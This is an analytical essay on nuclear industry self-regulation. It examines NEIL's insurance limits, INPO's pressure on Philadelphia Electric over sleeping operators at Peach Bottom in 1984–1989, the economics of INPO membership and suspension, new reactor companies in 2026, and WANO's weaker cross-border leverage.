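The claim shows that a mutual of this size can absorb one very expensive failure. It is weaker evidence about whether INPO's ratings help NEIL predict its losses, because the plant's grades are confidential and a rating of how well people run a reactor is probably a poor guide to whether a one-off construction job will go wrong.

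NEIL seems to have responded by reducing its cover for this kind of work. The 2014 South Texas policy limits cover to $50 million for damage arising from any of ten types of large project, the first of which is steam generator replacement. An owner can avoid the limit by showing that the project did not cause the damage. The main coverage clause of the 2001 policy has no such limit. There is no reason for the change in the later policy, but Crystal River is the obvious one.

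With the new limit, the plant's owner would bear most of the cost of a similar failure, at least under the primary policy. This gives owners a strong reason to plan such projects carefully, and NEIL did not need an INPO rating to create it. The limit also means that members of the mutual share less of their risk with each other.

Two accidents that each used up the full $1.5 billion limit would test NEIL's finances more than Crystal River did. Crystal River cost little more than half of one limit and released no radiation. AM Best names two full-limit accidents as a possible source of financial stress, and NEIL (2025) says its mission includes having the resources to cover them. After a serious nuclear accident, members might have to pay their extra premiums just as the government was closing their own reactors.

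## Pressure on a failing plant: Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1989

INPO usually keeps its dealings with badly run plants confidential. The best-documented exception is Peach Bottom, where Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors it co-owned with three other utilities. The main source is a twelve-page letter, with seventeen attachments, that INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent to a committee of the company's directors on 11 January 1988. Pate wrote it to persuade the directors, so it gives only INPO's side. But many of the attachments date from the time of the events, and the company's president, John Austin, did not dispute the facts in them.

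The letter and the NRC's records contain much stronger evidence that INPO caused several executives' departures than that it caused the shutdown. The usual account credits INPO with both. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, INPO's concerns "prompted the NRC to order a shutdown", and its criticism of the management then led to the executives losing their jobs.

### Two years of private warnings

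An INPO team visited Peach Bottom in December 1984 and found clear signs of decline. In early January it gave chief executive Lee Everett and Austin a written list of impressions that it would not put in the formal report. Managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront staff whose work fell short. Plant managers thought head office might overrule them if they enforced high standards, and people used company tradition as an excuse not to change.

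INPO came back earlier than normal, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. Before the exit meeting, Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low". At the meeting, INPO questioned in writing how far the company was "fulfilling its commitment to the industry", but did not threaten to suspend its membership.

The meeting, on 7 January 1986, went badly. Everett's managers had studied the findings beforehand and challenged any that looked weak. They won on four or five points, and the discussion then focused on those. Pate worried that INPO had not got its concern across, and sent Everett a special letter six days later. The team had recorded 431 deficiencies, and Pate argued that even if a fifth were wrong, the plant would still have far more than most. Of the 44 plants INPO had evaluated since its last visit to Peach Bottom, only three others had received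 the lowest grade. Pate told Everett that the company's managers were using their knowledge to show him that all was well, and that nothing would improve until Everett personally acknowledged the need for change.

Everett replied that Pate had misread the meeting and that the managers had raised their objections to help INPO improve its inspections. He accepted that the plant needed "significant improvement" and promised not to rest until INPO's teams rated it among the best.

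In April 1986 Pate met Everett and Austin privately in Philadelphia to discuss an incident the month before, in which operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate a reactor's power. INPO had warned its members about such errors in December 1983 and then issued a detailed report. Peach Bottom's training coordinator put that report on the operators' monthly reading list, but the operations engineer took it off because the plant considered its existing training adequate. An INPO investigator agreed that the accredited courses covered the right material, but none of the four operators involved had gone through the accredited initial course.

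A small INPO team also visited that month for a "progress check", which INPO carried out at plants with low grades. The team found improvements in several areas, but it also saw a technical adviser in the control room kick the operator of the running reactor behind the knee, so that his legs buckled. Supervisors saw the horseplay and did nothing. Pate sent the team's notes to Everett in May.

The regulator was having no more success. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) reports that in June 1985 a federal inspector saw an operator who appeared to be asleep, and that the agency called the company to a conference about it. A year later the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, having already fined it three times for violations involving such errors. The NRC's chairman met Everett privately in November 1986.

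The company responded by drawing up an improvement programme in 1985 and a larger one in 1986. It also put the manager of Limerick, its newer and better-rated plant, in charge of operating both plants. Neither programme changed how the crews behaved.

INPO evaluated Peach Bottom again in October 1986 and improved its grade from 5 to 4, even though old problems had decreased only slightly. The plant had 23 findings that repeated or continued earlier ones, compared with 25 the year before and 26 the year before that. INPO noted progress in some areas and asked the company to keep up the "improvement trend". It planned the next full evaluation for 10 to 12 months later, after allowing at most nine months following the grade of 5.

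This was a serious misjudgement, at least in hindsight. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), control-room staff at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties, mostly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. This went on for at least the five months before the shutdown, from about the end of October 1986. INPO's observers would have had trouble catching it, because a crew that knows it has visitors will probably stay awake.

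### Who got the plant shut down

In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric on contract and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them and once kept an engineer away from the controls. The engineers reported the crews' conduct to the company's managers and, when this achieved nothing, to the NRC.

The NRC's regional office received information on 24 March 1987 that operators were sleeping on duty, and on 31 March the agency ordered the plant to shut down. The plant had 36 hours to shut down one reactor, and the other was already off for refuelling. The NRC found that shift supervisors and the plant managers above them either knew about the sleeping and condoned it or should have known about it.

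The order did not rest on INPO's findings. Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director, cited the company's record of violations and the investigation then under way, as quoted in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum 2018). A later NRC assessment attributed the order to the agency's own previous review of the plant and "other pertinent information". The Deepwater Horizon commission also wrote that INPO's inspectors had reported employees asleep, but Pate's chronology first mentions sleeping when it reaches the NRC's order. INPO had earlier recorded horseplay and staff reading unauthorised material. INPO's low grades may have made NRC officials more willing to believe the engineers, but these records don't show that they did.

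The commission's statement that a 5 triggers a shutdown doesn't fit this case either. INPO told Everett about the first 5 nearly fifteen months before the NRC's order, and the company kept running the plant. By the time of the order, the grade was a 4. INPO gave the second 5 in October 1987, when both reactors had been shut down for more than six months.

INPO's 1987 definitions explain this. A 5 meant that the margin of safety was "measurably reduced" and that managers had to act immediately. INPO would ask for a shutdown only if it found a plant running "without an adequate margin of nuclear safety", under a separate procedure approved by its board. INPO may have made the rule stricter later, as the 2011 account suggests, but plants stopped receiving 5s soon afterwards, so any newer rule is untested.

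Before the shutdown, therefore, a grade of 5 brought Everett some unpleasant meetings and perhaps a higher insurance premium. Pate's chronology does not mention the annual meeting of chief executives, so it is unclear whether Everett had to explain the grade to the heads of other utilities.

### INPO goes to the directors

In April 1987 Everett asked INPO to form a panel that would advise on the plant's recovery. Pate chose one of his own assistants and four managers from utilities with good records. The company sent its recovery plan to the NRC in August without properly reviewing it with the panel. In the plan, the company blamed poor leadership at the plant, slow training of new operators and an outdated culture among the staff. It blamed head office only for being slow to recognise the problems.

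On 28 August Pate briefed a special committee of the company's directors, at their request. Pate thought that the plan might well satisfy the NRC but predicted that any changes would not last, because head office still ran its nuclear plants the same way. Pate had observed crews at every commercial light-water plant in the country and believed that they had much the same ability and pride in their work everywhere. Pate therefore concluded that the crews at Peach Bottom behaved so much worse because of the climate that managers had created. The plan would have made operators undergo psychological assessment, and Pate pointed out that they could fairly ask why their managers did not have to.

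Austin went to Atlanta on 10 September to rebut this. He told Pate that outside consultants had studied the question in depth and found the problems were confined to the plant. The next day the consulting firm's president contacted Pate to say that the problems began at head office, and that he had told Everett and Austin so some weeks earlier. Pate did not accuse anyone of dishonesty, but he took this as another sign that senior managers could not face the problem.

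Three days later the company publicly told the NRC's commissioners that the problems were mainly at the plant. The chairman, Lando Zech, rejected this and said, "I need results." On 8 October the NRC put off further review of the plan until the company revised it, and on 9 October the company announced a reorganisation. When INPO's team presented its new findings and the second 5 later that month, Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

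INPO also struggled to get the facts. In early December the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation into the sleeping. Austin gave in only after a long telephone call in which Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know. INPO's reviewer found about seven inches of paper, mostly interviews, and no written analysis. The interviews described worse behaviour than the company had reported to INPO or the panel, including rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

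Pate used all of this in the January letter to the directors, calling the plant's condition "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". Operators and plant managers had lost their posts, but apparently nobody at head office had been held accountable. Pate argued that moving the same managers into new jobs would not help, and that hiring one outsider to run the nuclear side would not be enough.

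INPO asked Everett to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners, and the NRC's chairman and other senior officials, and it supplied a copy for every director. NEIL could reconsider the plant's insurance, the co-owners were losing money while the plant stood idle, the NRC would decide when it could restart, and the directors could replace Everett. Until then, INPO had put its case mainly to Everett and Austin, whose performance was now in question.

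The letter was much blunter than INPO's usual reports. Two months earlier, in the covering letter to a report on Philadelphia Electric's head office, Pate had praised an "open attitude and desire to address problems". An executive used to that tone could have underestimated how worried INPO was.

### The executives leave

Austin sent Pate's letter to the NRC on 29 January with a note that accepted full responsibility but maintained that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". According to TMIA, a local group critical of the nuclear industry, Austin resigned on 3 February, after the criticism became public. The company called this a retirement in a press release, which the NRC has on file. It also announced on 7 March that the board had elected Joseph Paquette president and that he would succeed Everett as chief executive in April. Everett stayed on the board as chairman of its executive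 committee, so the Deepwater Horizon commission's word "firing" is too strong in his case.

The new head of nuclear operations was Corbin McNeill of Public Service Electric and Gas, one of the plant's co-owners. According to the NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988), that company had first lent McNeill to Philadelphia Electric in February. The loan came a month after INPO had asked for the co-owners to see the letter, but the records do not show whether the letter prompted it.

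INPO was one of several sources of pressure on the company. Zech had publicly rejected the company's explanation, which some people in the industry took as a hint that the top executives should go. According to TMIA's chronology, the governor of Pennsylvania petitioned the NRC in January for hearings on the company's management. In February the state's utility commission ordered the company to cut its rates by $37 million a year until the plant restarted. Replacement electricity was costing another $5 million a month. The company had begun looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear operations before Austin left.

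Some change in senior management was therefore likely anyway. But Austin left about three weeks after Pate wrote to the directors, and the company announced Everett's retirement about five weeks later. Pate had also asked for exactly this kind of accountability, while the NRC's written objections in October were mainly about the recovery plan and the company's failure to find its own faults. INPO's letter therefore probably made the changes faster and more thorough. The NRC later credited the company's improved response to "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations", which seems fair.

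The private warnings had failed to change the plant, but they were useful as evidence. Pate could show the directors dated letters and three years of repeated findings, so Everett and Austin could not plausibly claim that the crews' behaviour had surprised them. The directors also had a stronger reason to listen than they would have had in 1986, when the plant was earning money. It was now losing money every month and needed the NRC's permission to restart.

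### The fine and the restart

In August 1988 the NRC fined Philadelphia Electric $1.25 million, the largest fine it had imposed up to then. Stello had presented the case to the commissioners the month before, in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988). The company did not contest the fine, and the co-owners were liable for part of it (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). The NRC also fined 33 current and former workers between $500 and $1,000 each (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989).

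The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the shutdown's total cost to Philadelphia Electric at about $250 million, mostly for replacement power and work on the plant. That is about 200 times the fine. The co-owners sued Philadelphia Electric in July 1988 to recover their losses, and shareholders brought claims against Everett and Austin for mismanagement. If Everett complied with INPO's request, the co-owners already had three years of INPO's warnings in writing when they sued.

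The recovery plan had also changed. In its *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, Philadelphia Electric Company admitted that head office had failed to recognise how serious the problems were and so had not done enough about them. The company increased the number of management positions at the site from 23 to 54, and seven of the sixteen most senior line managers there came from outside the company. In an open letter at the front of the plan, Everett told employees that changes in culture "must start at the very top". The company announced his retirement less than a month later. Paquette, the new chief executive, told the NRC in April that the shutdown order had been necessary (NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988)).

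INPO returned to inspect the plant and the head office in September and October 1988. It found that operators needed more practice in the simulator and that managers needed to correct significant problems more effectively. Two days after INPO presented these observations, the company postponed the restart to the second quarter of 1989. The NRC accepted the recovery plan that same month but did not yet approve the restart. The sequence suggests that INPO's findings contributed to the delay, but TMIA gives only the dates.

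In April 1989, the NRC's commissioners approved the restart by three votes to none. One reactor stayed off until 22 May and the other until 11 December, according to Lochbaum.

Of the 39 control-room operators at the time of the vote, 24 had been there when the NRC closed the plant. The company had retrained all of them and replaced the high-backed chairs in the control room with less comfortable ones. The managers had changed much more. A memo on a commissioner's visit in March 1989, filed with Stello's paper, records extensive changes from shift managers up to the chief executive, with about half the new managers coming from outside. This fits Pate's view that the operators were much like those elsewhere and the managers were the real problem. It doesn't prove him right, since the operators also had new training and knew the NRC was watching them closely.

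### How INPO handles weak plants now

INPO does not appear to have published its current procedure in this much detail, and no comparable letter about a more recent case seems to be public. *Changing Business as Usual* describes closer attention and outside help for weak plants in 2011. These measures had much in common with the early steps at Peach Bottom.

The later steps bring in outsiders sooner. INPO can now take its concerns to a company's board without an invitation. At Peach Bottom, Pate first briefed the directors more than two and a half years after INPO's first warning to Everett, and only because they asked. In 1987 INPO "strongly urged" chief executives to show the grade to their directors but did not require it.

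In September 1987, an INPO spokeswoman would not say whether INPO had shared information about Peach Bottom with the NRC, and said that dealing directly with troubled plants was "the most appropriate way". By 2011, INPO notified the NRC when it found serious problems at a plant, and the two bodies met formally four times a year. A chief executive who disputes INPO's findings today therefore has less time before the directors and the regulator hear about them.

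Constant monitoring should help too. INPO traced twenty of the events that Peach Bottom reported between January 1985 and October 1986 to poor management and supervision of operators, and a similar run would now show up within months. But performance figures don't reveal that operators are sleeping unless something goes wrong.

A later episode at the same plant shows how hard such behaviour can be to detect. In March 2007 the NRC received allegations that security guards at Peach Bottom, by then owned by Exelon, were routinely sleeping in the room where they waited for an alarm. According to Lochbaum, the NRC asked Exelon about the allegations, and Exelon replied that the guards were attentive. A guard then told the security managers that he had videos of colleagues asleep, and they told him to stop filming. NRC inspectors checked in August and found the guards attentive. A New York television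 station broadcast the videos in September, and a week later the guard who had reported his colleagues was suspended.

The NRC issued a finding at the second-lowest of its four levels of significance, but it imposed no fine and did not close the plant. Lochbaum thinks this was inconsistent with its response to the same problem in 1987. The milder response is easier to defend than he suggests, because the guards were on standby and were not running a reactor. In both cases, people working at the plant revealed what inspectors had missed. INPO's part in the 2007 case is not public. Its reviewers would probably have learned more about the sleeping by talking to guards in private than by watching a shift that knew they were there.

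## What membership provides and what losing it would cost

INPO twice gave Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant its lowest grade but never suspended the company's membership. Suspension would have cut the company off from other plants' fault reports, data and experts, and put its insurance at risk. The threat of losing these benefits can influence a member only if INPO can withhold them from non-members and they are worth more to the member than the cost of doing what INPO asks.

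### Club goods

In *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, James Buchanan (1965) analysed goods between the purely private and the purely public. One example was the swimming pool, which people in rich places own privately and people in poorer places share. A fenced shared pool is a club good because many members can use it at once and keep everyone else out. Without the fence, people could swim without paying, and the club would have trouble collecting dues.

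Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, applied the theory to voluntary environmental programmes, whose members promise to do more than the law requires. These companies pay mainly by meeting the programme's standards, and any fee is usually minor. In return they can use the programme's good name with customers, regulators and campaigners. In symbols, a company gains from belonging if

V > D + K

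where V is the yearly value of what it would lose by leaving, D is its dues and K is the extra cost of meeting the standards. A benefit that outsiders also enjoy adds nothing to V, however useful it is. The nuclear industry's good safety record is a benefit of this kind, since a company that left INPO would still share in it.

Some evidence suggests that such clubs change behaviour. In an earlier paper, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities. Some had joined ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that cost $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility to set up. These facilities complied better with clean air rules than they would have otherwise, even after allowing for their past records. Potoski and Prakash credited the standard's reputation but had no direct evidence for this. The outside audits that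 usually came with certification may have mattered as much.

A better reputation can't be INPO's main attraction for utilities, because they all belong to it. As Potoski and Prakash point out, a programme that everyone joins does little to identify the leaders. Leaving would probably mark a company as bad, however. For a utility, V has to come mostly from INPO's services and from its standing with the insurer and the regulator.

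### What members receive

About 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had essentially the same failure. The shift supervisor worked out what was happening and prevented any damage. But nobody passed the lesson on to other plants, according to Jack Devanney, a blogger who is otherwise a severe critic of INPO. If the operators at Three Mile Island had known about the Davis-Besse failure, they might have recognised the stuck valve in time.

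INPO now requires its members to share such experience. According to INPO's 2007 report, American plants sent in more than 2,000 entries a year, typically less than 50 days after the event. When one plant found damage to a cylinder in an emergency diesel generator, for example, others could inspect their own generators before they failed.

The table lists the main benefits, with figures from the same report, and judges how easily INPO could withhold each one.

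| Benefit | Scale | What an outsider could get instead | Can INPO withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event reports | More than 2,000 entries a year | Utilities' public reports to the NRC | Partly |
| Assistance visits | 289 in 2006 | Advice from consultants | Yes |
| Experts on loan | More than 600 short assignments to INPO in 2006 | Private exchanges with other utilities | Mostly |
| Benchmarking data | Figures from every plant each quarter | Published NRC data | Mostly |
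| Training support | Nearly 1,000 people on courses in 2006 | Its own training, with closer NRC inspection | Yes |
| Standing with NEIL | Nearly all American nuclear property insurance | Very little | Only if NEIL's board agrees |

INPO could stop sending event reports to a former member, but its members are safer if even a company they have expelled receives them. If that company had an accident that a report about a dangerous valve would have prevented, every other operator would suffer.

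The benchmarking data are easier to withhold and harder to replace. Each company supplies figures for its own plants and sees everyone else's, so a company that left would have only its own. The data may soon become more valuable. Jeff Place told Gallier that INPO is working with two other industry bodies on a language model that will draw on INPO's more than 40 years of data.

An expert helping one plant can't help another at the same time, so assistance visits are not a pure club good. INPO gives priority to the plants that most need to improve. Weak plants therefore have the most to lose from suspension, and they are also the ones INPO might want to threaten with it. But managers won't miss the help unless they know they need it. Philadelphia Electric's managers, for example, spent years arguing that their problems were smaller than INPO believed.

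Membership also helps companies with the regulator through accreditation. INPO's *New Nuclear*, a web page for companies planning reactors, lists accreditation among the benefits of joining. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, admires INPO. His view is well informed but not neutral, because he worked there on loan from a utility starting in June 2024, according to Nuclear News.

### Dues and the complaint about paperwork

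INPO's budget of about $110 million comes to a little under $1.2 million a year for each of the roughly 95 American reactors. At the ordinary prices used earlier, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns that much above its running costs in about 29 hours, so membership pays for itself if it prevents that much lost output each year.

Utilities also lend INPO their staff. INPO expected to borrow 650 people for short assignments in 2025. If each was away for four weeks, that would be about 50 years of work, or roughly half a full-time employee per reactor. Acting on INPO's findings can cost far more. The $10 million safety measure in the earlier example would cost more each year than one reactor pays in dues over eight years.

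Devanney argues that INPO has become "a bloated, paperwork obsessed apparat" because it has no competitors. He says, without giving a source, that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. He thinks INPO's concern with safety culture means that nobody weighs the cost of a precaution against its benefit. He also argues that the large utilities that control INPO have little reason to welcome new competitors. He would let plants choose among rival inspection firms that their insurers accept, as shipowners do.

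INPO does not appear to have grown much lately. Its budget rose by about 35 per cent between 2007 and 2025, while consumer prices rose by roughly half, and its permanent staff stayed at about 300. But an organisation can be bloated without growing, and these figures leave out the hours that plant staff spend preparing for visits and writing reports, which is where paperwork would mostly show up.

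INPO answers that good practice saves money. Place told Camacho that "you see costs come down" as plants improve together, and Camacho cites 1998 modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed a fall in unexpected shutdowns to INPO's work. Devanney himself considers INPO's inspectors far better than the NRC's and thinks INPO helped shorten refuelling outages. The dues look like good value on this evidence, but some of the work INPO asks for could still be wasteful.

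If inspectors competed, a plant that disliked its findings could hire a more lenient one, unless insurers were strict about which inspectors they accepted. Having several inspectors would also make it harder to compare every plant on the same data.

### Suspension, the threat INPO has never used

INPO's 2007 report describes a special procedure for members that ignore INPO's programmes, refuse to fix a significant safety problem or keep performing badly. If pressure on the chief executive and the directors gets no response, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

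INPO said on a 2025 web page that every company with a licence to build or run a commercial American reactor has kept "continuous membership", so it evidently hadn't suspended any of them by then.

INPO has never suspended a member in roughly a thousand company-years of membership, but the threat of suspension may still be effective. As with the NRC's power to keep a plant shut, even a small chance that suspension would stop a reactor for a year could be enough to make its owner comply. Members were cooperating in nearly all of those company-years, so the record is weak evidence of what would happen to a company that flatly refused.

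The threat of suspension might be empty, because carrying it out could hurt the members who impose it. INPO could no longer monitor the plant just when it was most worried about it. Suppose a badly run plant has a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of a serious accident while INPO monitors it, and 0.4 per cent if it keeps running without INPO. As in the earlier example, an accident would cost the other firms $9.8 billion. If the plant stays open after the suspension, their expected loss rises from $19.6 million a year to $39.2 million. If it closes, their expected loss from that plant falls to zero. With these numbers, the other firms gain from a suspension only if the plant is more likely than not to close.

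INPO can't close the plant, so its threat to suspend a member is credible only if NEIL would cancel the insurance and the NRC would then act against the licence. If INPO's board expected either to hesitate, it would have good reason to hesitate too. Antitrust law, which restricts how competitors may shut out a rival, could also make the board cautious. But suspending one company might frighten the others into behaving better, which could justify some extra risk at a single plant.

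In practice, INPO gives failing plants more attention. Under the 2007 policy, it can put a persistently weak plant in a "special focus" category and have a board of INPO and industry executives regularly review its progress. At Peach Bottom, it sent an advisory panel and then took its case to the company's directors. These steps put pressure on managers while INPO continues to oversee the reactor. Suspension makes more sense against a company that won't let inspectors in, because INPO has much less oversight to lose there.

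### The new reactor companies of 2026

The Energy Department's reactor pilot programme is a test of what INPO membership is worth to companies that can run a reactor without it. In April 2026, Camacho asked all nine companies in the programme about INPO. Only Natura Resources had joined INPO's supplier programme, in which companies exchange experience with the utilities without becoming full members. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics didn't respond.

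Aalo wanted to know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors, and said that adapting INPO's model to them raised questions that needed careful thought. Scott Morris, the former NRC official, told Camacho that start-ups question anything that doesn't directly help them make money. They also haven't seen INPO make a plant more reliable, so they see it as more red tape. Many want to keep their designs secret, which is less of a concern among the older utilities.

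INPO replies that an accident at any company's reactor would hurt them all. It has invited newcomers onto an advisory committee where they can influence how it works, and it signs non-disclosure agreements to protect their designs. By April its supplier programme had 11 reactor vendors, including established firms such as Westinghouse. INPO had also signed agreements with seven more companies and begun talks with another five. Place said these were most of the front-runners, but INPO had not yet spoken to some of the pilot companies. In January he had told Gallier that INPO hadn't decided what to do about the pilot reactors. So the number is low partly because INPO started slowly.

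Valar's reactor went critical, meaning it sustained a nuclear chain reaction, on 18 June in a tent-like building in the Utah desert. *Red, white and glowing blue* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported worries that the rush was compromising safety. Five new designs went critical between June and early November, according to POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026). Oklo's test reactor in Texas went critical in August, and the Energy Department has since cleared it for unrestricted operation, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026).

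The companies could do this without INPO because the Energy Department authorises the pilot reactors. The NRC's insurance and training rules, which make membership so valuable to a utility, apply to companies the NRC licenses. Place expects the pilot companies to go commercial eventually, and any that then use the NRC's standard licensing routes will have to meet the training rule.

TerraPower, which is not in the pilot, has taken one of those routes. In March 2026 the NRC gave it a construction permit for a 345-megawatt reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, which won't be finished until about 2030. On 21 July TerraPower announced that INPO had accepted it as an operating member, the first advanced reactor company to join (Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026)). This is only one case, but it fits the pattern of companies joining INPO when they need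 a commercial licence.

Membership may also do more for a newcomer's reputation than for a utility's. In TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026), chief executive Chris Levesque presented membership as proof of the company's "unwavering commitment to safety". Such an endorsement is useful to a start-up with no operating record, although it will be less useful once its rivals have it too.

Potoski and Prakash expect stricter clubs to attract fewer members. Nash found a related pattern in government-run environmental clubs, where those offering companies the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members, apparently because of how agencies design such programmes. INPO has combined strict standards with full membership among the utilities, probably because they would lose so much by leaving. It has no such leverage over the pilot companies, but it needs them to join because their accidents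 would hurt its members, so it has a reason to ask less of them. It is already working with newcomers to adjust its accreditation process to their needs. The NRC's training rule limits how far it can relax that process, but no federal rule sets a minimum for its plant evaluations.

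## What WANO can do across borders

INPO's threat to suspend a member works only if NEIL and the NRC would act too. WANO has no single insurer or regulator to back it. By the end of 2014 it had reviewed plants in 31 countries or areas, according to its *2014 Year-End Highlights Report*, and governments own many of its members. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* explains that WANO's peer reviews grew out of INPO's. Comparing the two therefore gives some idea of which sanctions and incentives need a common regulator or insurer.

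### What members must accept

Membership is voluntary, according to WANO's *Who are our members*, but every commercial operator has joined. Before Fukushima, some did little beyond joining. WANO's managing director reported in a lecture, *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2011), that 21 stations had missed the goal of a peer review every six years, with gaps of up to 10 to 13 years. About 30 reactors, or 7 per cent of the world's total, sent no event reports, although WANO wanted at least one a year from each reactor.

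In October 2011 WANO's members unanimously approved stricter rules. *WANO expands scope of activities*, a news summary reposted by Kearney (2011), mentions "sanctions to apply for non-compliance" but doesn't specify them. World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* reported the same vote without mentioning sanctions.

The four-yearly reviews and their follow-up visits are compulsory. A separate team examines each company's head office every six years, including how it oversees its plants. Nuclear Plant Journal says another organisation's review can count towards the four-year requirement if WANO judges it equally rigorous. WANO's *Peer review* lists INPO, the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Japanese industry body JANSI as organisations whose reviews could qualify.

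WANO does seem to carry out the reviews. It took about 21 years to complete its first 500 and about 13 to complete the next 500. But the faster pace doesn't prove that members feared sanctions. In 2013 WANO told Nuclear Engineering International that it was increasing its staff from 170 in 2011 to nearly 400, and that three of its four regional centres needed more people to meet the four-year target. Some of the earlier gaps may therefore have come from a shortage of reviewers.

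WANO also carries out a pre-startup review of each new reactor, usually several weeks before the operator first loads fuel. Kim explains in *WANO Services to support successful New Nuclear Reactor deployment* that the team watches the crew in a simulator and checks whether the organisation has moved from a construction mindset to an operating one. If the reactor still hasn't started a chain reaction more than a year after the review's exit meeting, WANO should review it again.

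Kim, a WANO official, reports that all the new units hosted this review. Even Iran's Bushehr plant had one, in 2011. Kim also credits WANO's support for the safe start of about 60 units, but there are no unreviewed reactors to compare them with. WANO can't stop an owner from loading fuel if the review goes badly.

Event reporting has improved too. WANO's chairman, Jacques Regaldo, said in 2013 that no "silent units" remained, meaning that WANO received at least some reports from every reactor, though not necessarily a report of every event. *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2012) says that the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea lost all its alternating-current power for 12 minutes in February 2012, and that the station manager concealed this from both the regulator and head office. A manager willing to do that would probably not tell WANO either.

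Shared fate can lead operators to respond without any sanction, at least for a few months. Six days after the Fukushima accident began, WANO asked its members to check their defences against floods, earthquakes and loss of power. By August it had replies for every commercial reactor except those at the two Fukushima sites. The replies were fairly candid. The most common gap, recorded 218 times, was that equipment needed in an earthquake had no seismic rating.

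### A grade for the chief executive

WANO has graded plants only since its post-Fukushima reforms, several decades after INPO began. Its scale runs from 1 (best) to 5, like INPO's. Nuclear Plant Journal describes the WANO grade as confidential feedback for chief executives on how a plant's safety compares with that of other plants worldwide.

WANO does not appear to hold anything like INPO's private meeting of chief executives. It has about 130 members and holds a general meeting only every two years. About 600 people attended the 2011 meeting, far too many for a frank discussion of a member's maintenance backlog. The boards of WANO's regional centres would be more suitable for that discussion.

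Members can still learn something about one another from their private website, which holds the results of peer reviews of operating plants and of some pre-startup reviews, according to WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025). If those results name the plants, a chief executive can look up another company's results, but that is much less embarrassing for the other company's chief executive than having to answer questions in person.

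Vladimir Asmolov, then WANO's president, argued in 2012 for publishing the reviews. Regaldo rejected the idea in 2013 because "people say things differently when they know what they say is public". WANO also refused to share the results of a peer review of its own offices, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the reviewers.

Grading plants against one another makes grade inflation, which is a risk at INPO, less likely. But if safety declined at every plant at once, the grades might not show it.

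### When a member ignores the findings

INPO's founders gave it authority to press individual members to change, according to INPO's account in an NRC document. WANO does not appear to have published a procedure for doing the same, and there seems to be no public record of it suspending or expelling a member. WANO's *Independent Oversight* (2018) discusses escalating a concern, but it is a guide for a company's internal inspectors.

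WANO starts by offering plants help. It places each plant in an "engagement category" based only on performance, and its experts explain the result to the plant's managers in an executive review meeting, according to WANO's *Overview of services*. Weak plants then get more support. WANO's chief executive, Naoki Chigusa, told Dalton (2026), in *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends*, that members who recognise a decline ask for further support. Managers like those at Peach Bottom, who denied their problems for years, probably wouldn't ask.

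If that fails, the regional centre or the London office can write to the company's chief executive, as Zack Pate of INPO wrote to Lee Everett. The head-office reviews should make such a letter more convincing, because reviewers can trace a plant's problems to decisions made at head office.

WANO's governors can also put pressure on members that ignore it. According to WANO's *Governance and structure*, the global board has three seats for each of the four regional centres, plus seats for the chair, the president and the chief executive. The head of the largest member in each region automatically gets a seat. A small operator that relies on its larger neighbours for advice may listen to them. But if the largest member is the one ignoring WANO, its head sits on the board that would have to act against it.

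Appealing to a chief executive's superiors is also less predictable outside the United States. Philadelphia Electric's directors answered to shareholders, but the directors of a state-owned company may answer to a government that needs the electricity and resents foreign criticism, so the appeal might fail. But a government worried about its reputation could replace a chief executive faster than most company boards would.

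Suspension looks like a poor threat. In the last section's example, suspending the owner of a badly run plant raised the other firms' expected loss from $19.6 million a year to $39.2 million if the plant stayed open. If suspension had only a 10 per cent chance of closing the plant, the expected loss would be about $35.3 million (0.9 × $39.2 million), still well above the loss without suspension. A foreign accident might cost each firm less than a domestic one, but that would reduce all these figures in proportion, so suspension would still be the worse choice.

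After Russia invaded Ukraine, WANO had an opportunity to exclude a member for reasons unrelated to peer review. Russian forces had held the Zaporizhzhia plant since early March 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*. On 31 March, WANO's board let the Ukrainian operator, Energoatom, transfer its 15 reactors from the Moscow centre to the Paris centre, as *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022) reported. WANO did not expel the Russian state operator, Rosenergoatom, whose director general is still listed as one of the Moscow centre's governors.

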